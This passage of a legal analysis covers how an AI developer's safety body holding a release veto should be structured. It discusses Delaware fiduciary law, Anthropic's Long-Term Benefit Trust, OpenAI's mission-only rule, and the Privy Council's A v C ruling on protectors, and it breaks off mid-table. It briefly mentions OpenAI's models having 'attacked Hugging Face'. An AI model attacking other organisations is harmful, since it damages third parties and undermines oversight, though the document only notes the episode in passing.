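Stockholders generally owe one another no fiduciary duties and may vote as they like. *The Lost History of Transaction-Specific Control* (Pollman and Will, 2025) explains that controlling stockholders are the exception, and that even they owe duties only in limited circumstances. Control used to mean a majority of the votes, or close to a majority combined with actual control of the business. Over the years, Delaware's courts found that stockholders with smaller and smaller stakes had control.

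The legislature fixed a definition in March 2025, when it amended section 144 of the corporation law. Under the Delaware State Senate's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2025), nobody is a controlling stockholder without meeting one of three tests:

- owning or controlling most of the votes in the general election of directors, or in the election of directors who hold a majority of the board's votes;
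- having the right to cause the election of a board majority "selected at the discretion of such person";
- holding at least a third of the votes together with managerial authority, so that the holder's power is equivalent to that of a majority stockholder.

The LTBT appears to meet the first test through its single Class T share. Whether it meets the second is less certain, because it needs another approval to fill one of its four seats and so chooses only three directors on its own. The OpenAI Foundation, which appoints every director of the PBC, meets both tests.

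Anthropic's founders may be controlling stockholders too. Their single share carries 50.1% of the vote on general stockholder matters, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The trust would still meet the definition, which depends on the power to elect directors, not on whether someone else could later override it.

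#### The limited duty in *Sears Hometown*

Controlling stockholders owe much less than trustees do when they vote. The fullest statement of their duties is Vice Chancellor Laster's 2024 opinion in *In re Sears Hometown and Outlet Stores, Inc. Stockholder Litigation*. Edward Lampert controlled a retail company through his investment funds. A committee of independent directors planned to liquidate the loss-making half of the business, and Lampert thought this would destroy value. He used his votes to adopt a bylaw that required the board to approve the liquidation twice, thirty business days apart. He also removed the two committee members who seemed most determined to proceed. A trust that wanted to stop an AI release through its power over the board would have to do something similar.

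Laster held that a controlling stockholder who votes to change the status quo must not harm the company or its minority stockholders intentionally or through gross negligence. Directors must also actively promote the company's interests. A controller who declines to vote, or votes against a change, owes no enforceable duty, even if the board thinks the change would be best for everyone.

Because Lampert had interfered with the board's authority, he had to prove that he was pursuing a proper end in good faith and by reasonable means. He did so despite having prepared no detailed analysis, because he had discussed the plan with the committee and understood the risks of liquidating shops. He did have to pay about $18 million for later buying out the other stockholders at an unfair price. The LTBT's trustees are unlikely to face that kind of liability because, as Anthropic points out, they have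 no financial stake in the company.

If the LTBT removed directors to stop a release, it would change the status quo, and *Sears Hometown* would apply. If it did not change the board, it would owe the stockholders no duties as a controller, though its trustees might still be in breach of trust. Routine elections are less clear. Dechert's *Delaware Court of Chancery Identifies Fiduciary Duties and Standard of Review* notes that the court did not decide how closely to review a controller who changes the status quo on a "clear day", when there is no immediate dispute over the company's plans.

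Under this rule, the same veto could carry full fiduciary duties or none, depending on which body of law a court applied. A refusal normally preserves the status quo, because the model stays unreleased. If Tarnbrook's founders had attached the consent right to a special share carrying a majority of the votes for directors, its holders could probably refuse without owing any fiduciary duty to the other stockholders. Under Delaware's trust statute, however, a person who disapproves a trustee's proposal is presumed to act as a fiduciary.

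*Sears Hometown* also concerned an ordinary company. A safety trust that replaces directors to delay a model knows the delay will cost stockholders money, and a plaintiff could call this intentional harm. The better view is that a PBC's stated public benefit is part of the corporation's purpose, so protecting it is a proper end, though Laster did not have to consider that argument.

Even if the trustees lost, they would probably not owe damages for carelessness alone. The 2025 amendment limits a controller's liability for damages to disloyalty, bad faith, knowing illegality and improper personal benefit. A court could still undo a grossly negligent vote. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the amended section in February 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Safe Harbor Procedures for Conflicted Transactions*.

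### Whether the veto should carry duties

The first argument for a non-fiduciary veto is that it makes recruitment easier. The drafters of the uniform act exempted doctors because they feared that a doctor who faced fiduciary liability might refuse to serve. An AI researcher might react the same way to a post that offers no share of the profits but carries the risk of being sued over a multibillion-dollar product. The second argument is speed, because fiduciaries who expect a lawsuit take legal advice and build a record, and ten days leaves little time for either. A personal veto would also make most suits by disappointed stockholders easy to dismiss, as the Mount case was. The Bermuda litigation lasted years because nobody knew on what grounds fiduciary protectors could refuse, a question that would hardly have arisen if their power had been personal.

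These drawbacks are real, but the proposed remedy would protect bad decisions as well as good ones. A personal power would shield a member who consented in return for a consulting contract just as well as one who refused on principle. A safety body can fail by refusing too readily or by giving in, and most of the pressure is toward giving in, because the company wants its consent. Stockholders who lose money from a refusal have a reason to sue, whereas the people whom a bad release might injure often won't know there was a vote.

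If a veto holder is not a fiduciary, the beneficiaries may also have nobody to sue when a veto causes a loss. Under section 3313, a Delaware trustee who needed an adviser's consent and did not get it is not liable for the resulting loss, except for wilful misconduct or gross negligence. This makes sense if the adviser takes on the responsibility instead. Morley and Sitkoff think it self-evident that whoever holds a power is best placed to bear the duty that goes with it, and the great majority of state statutes treat trust directors as fiduciaries of some kind.

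The comparison with doctors is weaker than it looks, because AI safety researchers have no equivalent licensing body. A doctor exempt from the uniform act still has to follow medical ethics and can lose her licence, but an exemption would leave researchers much less accountable. Instead of an exemption, founders can address the fear of liability with insurance, an indemnity from the company or a clause excusing honest mistakes. They can also limit when the duty arises. The uniform act allows a settlor to create a power whose holder need not act until someone makes a request, so the holder doesn't have to monitor the trust continuously.

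On balance, a safety body should hold its veto as a fiduciary. Fiduciary duties make it harder to recruit members, but loyalty is the reason for having outsiders at all, and the founders can protect careful members from liability without giving up that loyalty.

### What the drafter has to write

Tarnbrook's founders could have avoided most of this uncertainty with one more sentence in the certificate:

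> When the safety body gives, refuses or fails to give consent, each member acts in a fiduciary capacity and owes the duties of a trustee of a Delaware purpose trust.

"Fails to give" covers a member who never replies, a case on which Delaware's trust statute is unclear. The wording refers to a trustee because, as Morley and Sitkoff complain, most state statutes call a trust director a fiduciary without specifying what kind. Trustees, company directors and agents have different duties, and without that reference lawyers could spend the ten days arguing over which set applied. "Each member" ties the duty to the office, so it passes to successors.

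A founder who wants a personal power has to be equally explicit, and may not be able to create one in a state with the uniform act. Calling the body a "protector" is not enough, since the title can mean opposite things in Delaware and South Dakota. Relying on a statutory default is also risky if the body is a trust that can move, because a trust that moves its main place of administration to a state with the uniform act comes under the act for later decisions.

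If the body is a trust that holds shares, the trust agreement should set out the trustees' duties to the trust's purpose. The company's certificate of incorporation should separately state that casting a vote or removing a director to prevent a serious safety risk serves the corporation's own purpose. A court would not have to treat that statement as conclusive, but the trustees could use it to answer a claim that they set out to harm the stockholders.

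## To whom the duty is owed

Even if Tarnbrook's certificate gave each of the five members the fiduciary duties of a trustee of a Delaware purpose trust, they would not know to whom or to what they owed loyalty, because those duties depend on the purpose the trust's founder declares. Loyalty to the stockholders and loyalty to the public could require opposite votes on the same model.

### The beneficiary rule and two ways around it

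Trust law has long required trustees to answer to somebody. As VanHofwegen recounts in *Morice v. The Bishop of Durham*, Ann Cracherode left the residue of her estate to the bishop in trust for "such objects of benevolence and liberality" as he chose, without requiring that they be charitable. Her next of kin, William Morice, asked the Court of Chancery to declare the gift invalid, and in 1805 he won. A court enforces a trust at the request of someone entitled to its performance, and this trust had no such person. If the bishop had spent the money on dinners for his friends, nobody could have complained, and a judge would have struggled to decide whether that counted as liberality.

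A private trust needs identifiable beneficiaries. Charitable trusts are the long-standing exception, because a public official, usually the attorney general, can go to court on the public's behalf. OpenAI's structure relies on this exception, although its Foundation is a nonprofit corporation and not strictly a trust. The Delaware Department of Justice says that the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, and that OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity".

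Delaware's purpose trust statute is a second exception. Section 3556 of title 12 (text from Counsel Stack) requires only a declared purpose that is "not impossible of attainment". Morris Nichols' *Delaware Trust Act 2025 Legislative Update* (2025) lists some purposes people choose, including keeping a car collection together, maintaining a cryogenically preserved person or animal, and looking after a business. Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 103*, which became law in August 2025, made the enforcer of such a trust a fiduciary by default. It applies to trusts "whenever created", so it covers Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which dates from 2023.

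The LTBT's purpose includes profit for stockholders, which would probably have disqualified it as a charity.

But section 3556 solves only half of the problem in *Morice*. It provides someone to complain about the trustees, who might otherwise go unchallenged, but a judge must also be able to tell whether they have breached their duties. "The long-term benefit of humanity" is not much narrower than "benevolence and liberality", and the section doesn't expressly require a precise purpose. A founder could therefore create a valid safety trust whose trustees could defend almost any decision.

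### Loyalty to the stockholders or the company

Tarnbrook's model is exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software. Customers would use it to repair their own systems, and the directors expect it to bring in $100 million a month. The company's tests also show that a determined attacker could sometimes get past the safeguards and use the model against the control systems of small water utilities. These utilities are not customers and have no contract with Tarnbrook. Tarnbrook's engineers think that three more months of work would remove most of the risk.

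If the five members owed their duty to the stockholders, they would compare $300 million in lost sales with the likely cost of lawsuits, fines and a damaged reputation, and would probably consent. Harm to the people who drink the water would matter only so far as it cost Tarnbrook money, so it would hardly matter at all if nobody could trace an attack back to the model.

The ordinary rule for directors of a traditional corporation is that the stockholders' interest must always "be the end", within the law, and that directors may consider other people only as a means to that end. Vice Chancellor Cook (2026) contrasted this rule with the duties of public benefit corporation directors in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, the first written decision on those duties. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that Twitter's directors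 would have breached their duties by refusing to sell to Elon Musk, even if they had thought him the wrong person to police a public forum, because he had offered so much money (*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, ABC News, 2026).

A duty owed to stockholders is the wrong one for a safety body, even though courts could apply it more easily than any alternative because they have long experience judging decisions about money. Stockholders already have directors to look after their interests, and the founders gave outsiders a veto because they feared that directors would put those interests ahead of safety.

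In an ordinary corporation, loyalty to "the company" is nearly the same as loyalty to its stockholders, though it sounds broader. In a public benefit corporation (PBC), it means balancing the interests of stockholders, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit, as section 365(a) of the Delaware Code requires. The five members may owe this duty by default if the certificate of incorporation gives them some of the board's duties along with part of its power.

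The balance formally includes everyone, since the utilities, their customers and the companies waiting to repair their software all count as people materially affected. But the section doesn't rank or weight the three interests, so the members could consent for the sake of stockholders and customers or refuse for the sake of the utilities. They would also be answering the same question the board had already answered. Tarnbrook would get a second opinion from people with no stake in the sales, which has some value, but less than a body with a different loyalty would have.

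### Loyalty to a mission

Members who served only Tarnbrook's mission of safe AI for the good of humanity would ask whether releasing the model now would advance that mission better than releasing it in three months. They would ignore the $300 million but would still consider the customers, whose software would stay vulnerable during the delay.

The competitor's expected launch of a similar model would matter to stockholders because Tarnbrook would lose sales. It would matter to the mission only if that model would give attackers much the same help anyway, because delaying Tarnbrook's model would then protect fewer people. The members would probably still refuse for now, though sensible people could disagree. A court could ask whether the members had really pursued the mission, but would struggle to decide whether their judgment was correct.

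#### What the LTBT's trustees serve

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has a mixed mission. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's explanation of the arrangement, contrasts it with the usual setup, in which directors are legally accountable to stockholders, and presents it as a way to align the company's governance with its mission. Anthropic's prospectus, with a different emphasis, describes the trust as helping to ensure that the company "responsibly balances its goals as a public benefit corporation", and those goals include the stockholders' financial interests.

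The prospectus is closer to how the trust's own lawyers describe its terms. Morley and colleagues write that the trust's purpose "mirrors the purpose of the company", so the trustees must ensure that the company combines profit with its mission. On a literal reading, they must secure profit as well as the mission, and trustees who tried to stop every profitable model would be in breach.

Anthropic's founders also believed that the company could lead on safety only if it led in technology and sales. A trustee who accepts this could count revenue twice, as one of the things to combine and as a means to the mission. If Tarnbrook's members had the LTBT's purpose, the $300 million would count both as profit and as money that keeps a careful developer at the front of the industry, so they might well consent.

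Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the LTBT looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That seems a fair reading of the purpose clause, but it may underrate the trustees. They have no financial stake in Anthropic, so they may give profit less weight than other people would under the same clause. However, the purpose as its lawyers describe it does not require them to, and future trustees could weigh profit differently.

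### Loyalty to humanity or to the people affected

Under the agreement with the California Attorney General, the OpenAI Foundation's directors owe duties to the nonprofit, its mission and its "public beneficiaries". Those beneficiaries are all of humanity, including OpenAI's customers, stockholders and competitors, and anyone its models might harm.

A trustee can choose fairly among three grandchildren whose interests conflict. But almost any decision made for eight billion people would help some of them and hurt others, and a court would have little basis for calling it unfair. In practice, a duty to humanity becomes a duty to a mission, because the body's members have to ask what would be good for people in general. Compared with a duty to the mission, a duty to humanity adds little except a public official who can go to court on everyone's behalf.

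A duty to the people whom the model puts at risk would be much more definite. Tarnbrook's members would put the water utilities and the households they supply first, and would refuse consent until the engineers had finished their work. This duty leaves out everyone who would gain from the release. If the founders widened it to cover everyone the release affects, the members would again have to weigh the customers' interests against those of the utilities and households.

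Under Delaware law, directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) must weigh outsiders' interests but owe outsiders no duty. The founders of a safety body could choose to have its members owe a duty directly to outsiders, but then any utility that suffered an attack might sue the members personally, and few people would accept the post.

A purpose trust avoids this difficulty because its trustees can act for people's benefit without owing them a duty. The founders can declare that the veto's purpose is to protect outsiders from serious harm, and name someone suitable to enforce that purpose.

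### Whether a duty to balance constrains anyone

The main objection to the PBC's three-way balance is that it permits almost everything. Suppose the directors score each option on the three interests and add up the scores, using weights they choose themselves. If releasing Tarnbrook's model now is better for the stockholders and delaying it is better for the people affected, here the utilities, the directors can justify either choice by giving enough weight to the group it favors. More generally, they can find weights to justify either of two options unless it is worse than the other on all three interests, which is true of few serious proposals.

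Experts also told the Associated Press that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when the public benefit "becomes costly".

Section 365(b) adds to the directors' freedom by treating a PBC director as having met her fiduciary duties to the company and its stockholders if her decision was informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Greco and Guarnera call this a statutory business judgment rule, after the doctrine under which courts usually decline to second-guess directors.

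*Drakes Landing* shows how much the rule protects. MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students, was short of cash in early 2025. Two of its lenders, which already held about a quarter of its stock, offered $20 million on terms that would give them nearly 85% of the stock. Holders of more than half of the stock objected and asked for a vote, but a committee of independent directors approved the deal without one.

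Some of the stockholders sued, and Cook dismissed their claims in July 2026. Their complaint said the committee had not looked hard enough for a better offer, which concerned only one of the three interests. They later argued that the committee had not balanced anything, but this was not in their complaint and they had no specific facts to support it. Cook treated the "sound judgment" test as a test for waste, which a decision fails only if the company gets essentially nothing for what it gives. Tarnbrook's directors expect $100 million a month, so they would pass easily.

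Section 365(c) further protects directors who have no conflict of interest. Such a director's failure to balance does not count as disloyalty or bad faith under the rules on exculpation and indemnity, unless the certificate provides otherwise. A founder who wants to strengthen the balancing requirement can add such a provision.

The duty does have some effect on procedure, because directors must learn about all three interests to be informed. Cook pointed out that the MPower plaintiffs had never asked for the company's books and records. A stockholder who obtained minutes showing that Tarnbrook's board had not discussed the utilities would have a better case than they did. Greco and Guarnera advise PBC boards to record in their minutes that they considered each interest. Amy Simmerman, who helped design the LTBT, sees the result as "significant protection and flexibility" for boards that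 are informed and disinterested and have a rational purpose (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*).

A balancing duty can make directors consider outsiders' interests but can rarely make them protect those interests. This may be reasonable for a board, which has to run a whole business and could not function if a judge reopened every compromise. A safety body makes far fewer decisions, and its members were chosen to focus on one kind of harm, so they need a duty that specifies when to refuse.

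### OpenAI's mission-only rule

OpenAI's agreements with the two attorneys general offer a different model. The PBC's charter requires its directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The rule also covers everything members of the Safety and Security Committee do in that role. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) calls the rule "a critical foundational requirement", but says it should also have expressly covered other decisions in which money may conflict with the mission, such as lobbying. Directors still balance the mission against other interests in those decisions.

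A court could apply OpenAI's rule more easily than a balancing test because the rule bars directors from considering a particular reason at all. Suppose a Tarnbrook director writes in an email, "We can't afford to lose $300 million, so let's approve it." Under section 365(a), the email would be evidence that she had considered one of the three interests she must balance. Under OpenAI's rule, it would be evidence of a breach, and the judge would not have to decide whether the model was safe.

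The exclusion also covers the Foundation's own financial interest as a stockholder in the PBC. Not For Private Gain put the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion in September 2026. A committee member cannot justify a decision by arguing that a higher share price would pay for more charitable work, because the rule forbids considering a stockholder's pecuniary interest.

A drawback of "any other interest" is that it appears to exclude the people affected as a separate consideration, so the water utilities would count only as part of the humanity that the mission is meant to benefit. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can do) benefits all of humanity, which covers more than safety. A director could honestly believe that releasing a powerful model widely serves that aim despite some risk to a few people. She could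 also argue that OpenAI needs revenue to carry out its mission, and the rule does not clearly prevent her from treating money as a means to that end.

People can also hide their reasons. Not For Private Gain asks whether OpenAI's decisions before its models attacked Hugging Face complied with the rule, but the public record does not show whether they did. The rule is harder to follow for people who sit on both boards, because they must remember which duty applies to each decision. OpenAI has agreed to give these directors annual training on this.

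The rule may also face a legal challenge, because it requires the board to ignore two of the three interests in section 365(a) on certain questions. The memorandum relies on section 141(a), which allows a certificate to vary how a corporation is managed. But section 361 gives the PBC provisions priority over the rest of the corporation law where their requirements differ, so a stockholder could argue that a charter cannot remove the balancing that section 365(a) requires. OpenAI could reply that section 365(a) concerns how the board manages the business as a whole, and that giving the mission priority on one subject is one way to strike the balance. That reply seems stronger, and Delaware's attorney general insisted on the rule, but *Drakes Landing* did not test it.

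### A ranked purpose for Tarnbrook

The founders could borrow the exclusion from OpenAI and put the outsiders' safety first:

The safety body's consent power exists to protect people outside the company from serious harm. Members may count a release's benefits to the public in its favour only if the company could not provide similar benefits later at much less risk. Members must disregard the financial interests of the company and its stockholders.

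If Tarnbrook's engineers are right about the facts, the members would refuse for now, because the customers could have a similar product in three months with most of the risk gone, and the lost sales would not count. A judge could check whether the members had considered the harm first and whether they had taken money into account, without deciding how dangerous the model was. The word "serious" matters because every model carries some risk, and giving safety absolute priority would stop them all.

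A veto could cost stockholders $300 million, a loss that the safety body may not consider but the board already has. The board balances all three interests and the safety body protects the one most likely to lose out, so the company as a whole arguably still balances them. This argument would also help to answer a challenge under section 365(a). The certificate should state that the safety body's five members do not share the board's balancing duty, in case section 141(a) would otherwise pass it to them.

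Some founders will object that if a careful developer goes bankrupt, a careless one will take its place. That is an argument about public safety, so the members should be able to consider it. The founders could let them consider a threat to the company's survival, but should not let them consider ordinary lost sales, because the directors would then make the same argument about every release.

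## Whether the veto holder checks the decision or makes its own

Suppose Tarnbrook's board has acted properly: it ran the tests its own policy required, discussed the results and voted for release. Three of the veto body's five members still think the release is a mistake, and they need to know whether they may refuse for that reason alone. Lawyers have argued about the same question in family trusts. If the role is narrow, the veto holder checks only whether the proposed decision is lawful and rational, and must consent if it is. If the role is wide, the veto holder judges the merits for itself and may refuse a lawful proposal.

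### The dispute in Bermuda

The Privy Council chose between the two roles on 19 March 2026 in *A v C*, which involved Bermudian trustees and their Jersey protectors. The case concerned 73 trusts, most under English law, that a businessman and his relatives had set up from the 1950s onwards. The trustees wanted to divide the property between his son's and daughter's branches of the family, with two thirds for the son's branch and one third for the daughter's as a starting point.

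They could not do this alone, because the protectors had vetoes over payments of capital and over the family's shares in the company the businessman had founded. Those shares were worth more when the trustees voted them as a block.

The protectors objected that it was unclear whether the trustees could later revoke the division, that the shares might lose value if the new owners could not agree on how to vote and sell them, and that the split was unfair. These objections concerned the plan's merits more than its legality. In October 2020 a Bermuda court had approved the preliminary proposals as, in principle, a proper use of the trustees' powers. If the protectors could ask only whether the plan was lawful and rational, they would have had little to object to.

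The deeds did not specify grounds for refusing consent, so the son's branch could argue for the narrow role and the daughter's branch for the wide one. The trustees and protectors stayed formally neutral.

### The case for the narrow role

Both Bermudian courts chose the narrow role. In the Supreme Court of Bermuda's *In the Matter of the X Trusts* (2021), Assistant Justice Kawaley accepted that the consent clauses, read literally, created a veto. But the deeds gave the trustees the power to deal with the property, and he inferred that the protectors' job was to make sure the trustees used that power properly. He also noted that the trustees had an indemnity against liability and the protectors did not. Professionals seldom take on large decisions without an indemnity, so he doubted that the protectors' role included making them.

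Gloster (2023), in *In the Matter of the X Trusts*, gave the Court of Appeal's main reasons for agreeing with him. She argued mainly that a veto on the merits takes the decision away from the trustees, whose job is to make it. Suppose the trustees want to pay money to one beneficiary, and the protectors think a second beneficiary should get some too. Both views are reasonable. If the protectors withhold consent, neither beneficiary gets anything, and the protectors have in effect made that decision, although the deed gives them only the power to consent to payments.

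Gloster also imagined trustees who want to pay for a young woman's degree. The settlor thinks university would be wasted on her, and her past conduct gives him some reason to think so. The trustees have considered this and believe she has changed. Gloster found it "very surprising" that protectors could stop the payment by siding with the settlor.

There were also practical arguments against the wide role. Two sets of paid professionals might do the same work, and nobody would have a clear way to settle reasonable disagreements between them. In the narrow role, a court could end any impasse by deciding whether the proposal was lawful.

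Kawaley did not think this reduced the protectors to a rubber stamp, because they could still test the trustees' plans and suggest alternatives. A court can make the same check, but *Protectors Powers* (Cooper, 2021), a critique of the narrow role, reports that Kawaley accepted that protectors do it more cheaply and quickly.

### Jersey's answer in *Piedmont and Riviera*

Three weeks after Kawaley's ruling, the Royal Court of Jersey circulated a draft judgment that reached the opposite result. The trustees of two family trusts, Piedmont and Riviera, had proposed in November 2019 to share out the assets. The protector, a professional company, was unwilling to consent. After more discussion, the trustees proposed a different division in early 2021, which the protector accepted. Some of the adult grandchildren argued that the protector had no right to withhold consent to a proposal that a reasonable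 trustee could make.

Sir Michael Birt, the presiding judge, rejected this argument. He reasoned that a protector who merely repeated the court's own check would be almost redundant. Settlors usually appoint themselves, or a friend or adviser whose judgment they trust, whereas someone who wanted a check on rationality would appoint a lawyer. He gave the example of a large payment to a young grandchild, which trustees would hardly be irrational to approve but which a settlor might want a protector to prevent. In the narrow role, Samuel, Ruth's accountant for thirty years, would have to approve £200,000 for her grandchild's restaurant if a sensible trustee could have agreed to it.

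Birt accepted that the wide role made deadlock more likely, but he thought that a settlor who requires consent has chosen that risk. He left open whether a court could step in if a deadlock was doing real damage. Gloster held that Birt had decided the case wrongly.

### Why the Privy Council chose the wide role

All five judges of the Privy Council disagreed with the Bermudian courts, according to the Privy Council's *Press Summary of A and 6 others v C and 13 others* (2026). Everyone had asked which of two roles the settlor had in mind, but Briggs and Richards asked what limits, if any, the deed and the general law placed on the veto. Ordinarily, someone whose consent is needed may refuse for any reason, subject perhaps to good faith. If a lease requires the landlord's consent for a pet, the landlord can simply refuse, unless the lease or a statute requires a reasonable ground. The narrow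 role therefore needed support in the wording of the deeds, and the judges found "simply no peg" for it.

The two courts read the same clauses in opposite ways. The protectors could waive their veto, even permanently, and Gloster took this as a sign that their role was modest. Briggs and Richards thought it strange that someone appointed to check the trustees could give up that role at will. Gloster also thought the veto was secondary to the trustees' own power, because the trustees could go ahead when joint protectors disagreed. Briggs and Richards replied that if the protectors' job was to check legality, this clause would let the trustees proceed even when one protector believed they were about to break the law.

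The clauses also required consent only for especially important decisions, whereas a settlor worried about unlawful conduct would probably have wanted protectors to check many more. The deeds did not reserve the post for lawyers either, and a professional trust company would be expected to take its own legal advice. The waiver clause seems to be weaker evidence than the other points, since letting a protector with a wide role give it up permanently is also odd.

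The son's branch argued that the protectors' fiduciary status confined them to the narrow role. It said beneficiaries are entitled only to lawful conduct from their trustees, so a protector acting for them has nothing more to protect. The judges called this view of the beneficiaries' rights "blinkered" because the settlor had designed a structure in which trustees and protectors worked together. The branch also argued that protectors, who serve the beneficiaries as a whole, cannot judge a plan that favours some over others. The judges answered that fiduciary duties adapt to the job a person has undertaken and do not define it.

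Protectors must still use the veto loyally and for its proper purpose, and paid protectors probably also owe reasonable care. None of these duties prevents a protector from refusing a lawful proposal.

The judges also declined to add the narrow role as an unwritten term. A court adds such a term only if the document would not work without it or if the term is too obvious to mention, and experienced judges had already disagreed about this one. The judges inferred that the settlors had left the gap deliberately.

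On delay and expense, the judges said that nobody had produced evidence of how the wide role works in practice, and that any extra cost would be small for these trusts. That answer suits a fortune of several billion pounds better than a trust the size of Ruth's. The judges described the risk of deadlock as "deliberately built into the structure". They held that the protectors could refuse the division on its merits, but did not decide whether the protectors were right about it.

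### Discussion before refusal

A protector with the wide role still has less discretion than a trustee. In a passage that Briggs and Richards quote at length, Birt explained that this is because the trustee decides first. The protector should often consent to a plan that benefits the beneficiaries, even if he would have chosen a better one. He should explain his concerns, and the trustee may then change the plan or persuade him. The Privy Council added that both have a duty to look for common ground. Caen and Hall (2026), in *A v C [2026] UKPC 11*, call this a "practical middle road", though the judges did not use the phrase.

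Under Birt's approach, a protector may suggest a solution but not dictate one. In the Jersey case, the protector had emailed the trustees its own proposed division. Birt saw nothing wrong with the email because it was only a suggestion, and the protector later consented to a very different division. If the protector had refused to accept any division but its own, it would have exceeded its powers.

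It is hard to say when a veto holder's suggestions become dictation. The law firm Macfarlanes, which acted for the losing side in *A v C*, asks in *The role of the protector* when the search for common ground becomes "holding a trustee to ransom". The firm also points out that if a decision has a deadline, a refusal settles the matter. A trustee who cannot vote shares on the day of the meeting has lost the chance to vote them, even if discussion continues afterwards.

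Lawyers disagree about how much work the wide role involves. Macfarlanes expects that protectors may have to follow the same process as trustees, which would make many protectorships too expensive to keep. Caen and Hall say the ruling imposes no such burden. Birt's account supports their view, since he treats consent as a separate decision about somebody else's proposal, but the Privy Council did not say how a protector should reach that decision.

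### How far the ruling reaches

The ruling interprets particular deeds, so a settlor can still choose either role, or something else, by using clear words. Its practical reach extends well beyond one family because deeds of the mid-1990s commonly used the same wording, as experts on all sides agreed. Walkers' *Consent as control* (2026) advises that a settlor who wants only a watchdog must now say so "in clear and unequivocal terms".

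The Privy Council's decisions bind Bermuda's courts but no American court. Ogier, an offshore law firm, expects the ruling to be persuasive in other leading trust jurisdictions. A Delaware judge could find it persuasive or prefer Gloster's reasoning. Delaware's trust statute does not specify which of the two roles a veto holder has. The uniform act gives slightly more support to the wide role, because it gives a veto holder a trustee's duties, and trustees normally judge the merits of what they do.

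Gloster's argument for deference is also weaker at an AI developer. It depends heavily on trustees and protectors serving the same beneficiaries, but Tarnbrook's directors must also consider the stockholders' money, so the argument for the wide role is stronger there than it was in Bermuda.

### Following the framework or judging the release

AI developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the tests a model must undergo and how much risk the company will accept. A safety body in the narrow role checks whether the developer followed its framework and whether a reasonable, well-informed board could approve the release. A body in the wide role decides for itself whether the release is wise.

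The narrow role has advantages. Part-time members can check a list of required tests more reliably than they can forecast an attack. Stockholders and staff can see the threshold in advance. The check would also catch serious failures, such as a test the company skipped to meet a launch date or a bad result management left out of the board's papers.

However, a narrow protector holds a trustee to a standard set by law, whereas a developer writes its own safety framework and can usually rewrite it. If the framework's threshold is too high, every release that meets it will pass. The framework is also written before the models it covers, so it may contain no test for a danger that nobody foresaw. And a company that only wants its compliance confirmed could hire an auditor, just as Birt's settlor could have hired a lawyer.

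Deadlock between a safety body and a board is also less of a problem than deadlock between trustees and a protector, which keeps money where it is and may leave a family suffering for years. If the safety body and the board disagree, the model stays unreleased, which is safer for anyone it might harm. The delay still hurts the company and people who would have benefited from the model.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the clearest signs of a wide role among the real bodies, because it can halt a release even if the company's own thresholds would allow the release.

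### The two roles in numbers

The figures in this example are invented. Tarnbrook's new model is risky enough to need the safety body's consent. Under a separate published threshold in the company's framework, such a model can be released if fewer than 5% of simulated attacks get past the safeguards. In the company's tests, 3% did.

Waiting three months to improve the safeguards would cost $300 million in sales. Most members believe that releasing the model now carries a 1 in 100 chance of an attack on water systems that would cause $50 billion of damage. Suppose that the three months of work would eliminate this risk, and that the members are allowed to weigh the company's losses against everyone else's.

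If the members' role is only to check the board's decision, they must consent when the company has run the tests, the result met the threshold, and the directors read the evidence and reached a conclusion that reasonable people could reach. The members' own estimate does not change this unless it rests on a fact that the board failed to consider.

In the wide role they compare the expected loss with the cost of delay:

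- At 1 in 100, the expected loss is $50 billion ÷ 100 = $500 million. This exceeds $300 million, so they may refuse.
- At 1 in 200, it is $50 billion ÷ 200 = $250 million. Delay now costs more than it saves, so the comparison favours consent.

The delay's expected saving equals its cost when the risk is 0.6%, or about 1 in 167. The result also depends on how much of the risk the delay would remove. If three months of work removed only half, the expected saving would be $250 million even at a risk of 1 in 100. That is less than the $300 million cost of the delay, so the members would have reason to consent.

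The directors might vote for release even if they agreed with the members' estimate. Suppose Tarnbrook is worth $20 billion. Its stockholders can lose no more than that, because they are not personally liable for the company's debts. Their expected loss from a 1 in 100 chance of disaster is therefore at most $200 million, which is less than the $300 million they would lose by waiting. Outsiders would bear the other $30 billion of the damage. The directors have wide freedom in how much weight to give those outsiders, so their decision could be lawful and rational even though the release was a bad bargain for everyone taken together.

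No test can show whether the chance of an attack like this is 1 in 100 or 1 in 200, and the veto holder's answer in the wide role depends on which it is. This is a good argument for the narrow role, which relies on a figure the company can measure. But the narrow role still involves a guess, because whoever set the threshold at 5% had to guess how much damage a model at that level might do, perhaps a year before this model existed.

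Birt's advice to accept some decisions one would not have made applies to close cases. At a probability of 1 in 150, the expected loss is about $333 million, only slightly more than the cost of delay, and a family protector would probably consent when the difference is that small. Tarnbrook's members have less reason to defer, because the directors answer to stockholders who would not bear most of the damage.

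Discussion may produce a better plan than waiting or a full release. Suppose the company could first release the model only to security firms it has vetted. This would cost $120 million in lost sales and cut the chance of disaster to 1 in 1,000, an expected loss of $50 million. The total of $170 million is lower than the cost of either alternative. The members could suggest this plan and explain why they would accept it. If they followed Birt, they would also have to consider any other plan that reduced the risk about as much.

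The members' purpose also affects the calculation. If the certificate required them to disregard the company's finances, they would leave out the $300 million and could refuse at 1 in 200 too. They would then weigh the $250 million against what the public would lose by waiting, such as three more months of unrepaired software.

### Wording that produces each role

The Privy Council's official case page, *A and 6 others (Appellants) v C and 13 others (Respondents)*, defines both roles in terms a drafter could adapt. The table applies those terms, and some common alternatives, to Tarnbrook.

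| Wording in the certificate | Role | May the members refuse at 1 in 100? |
|---|---|---|
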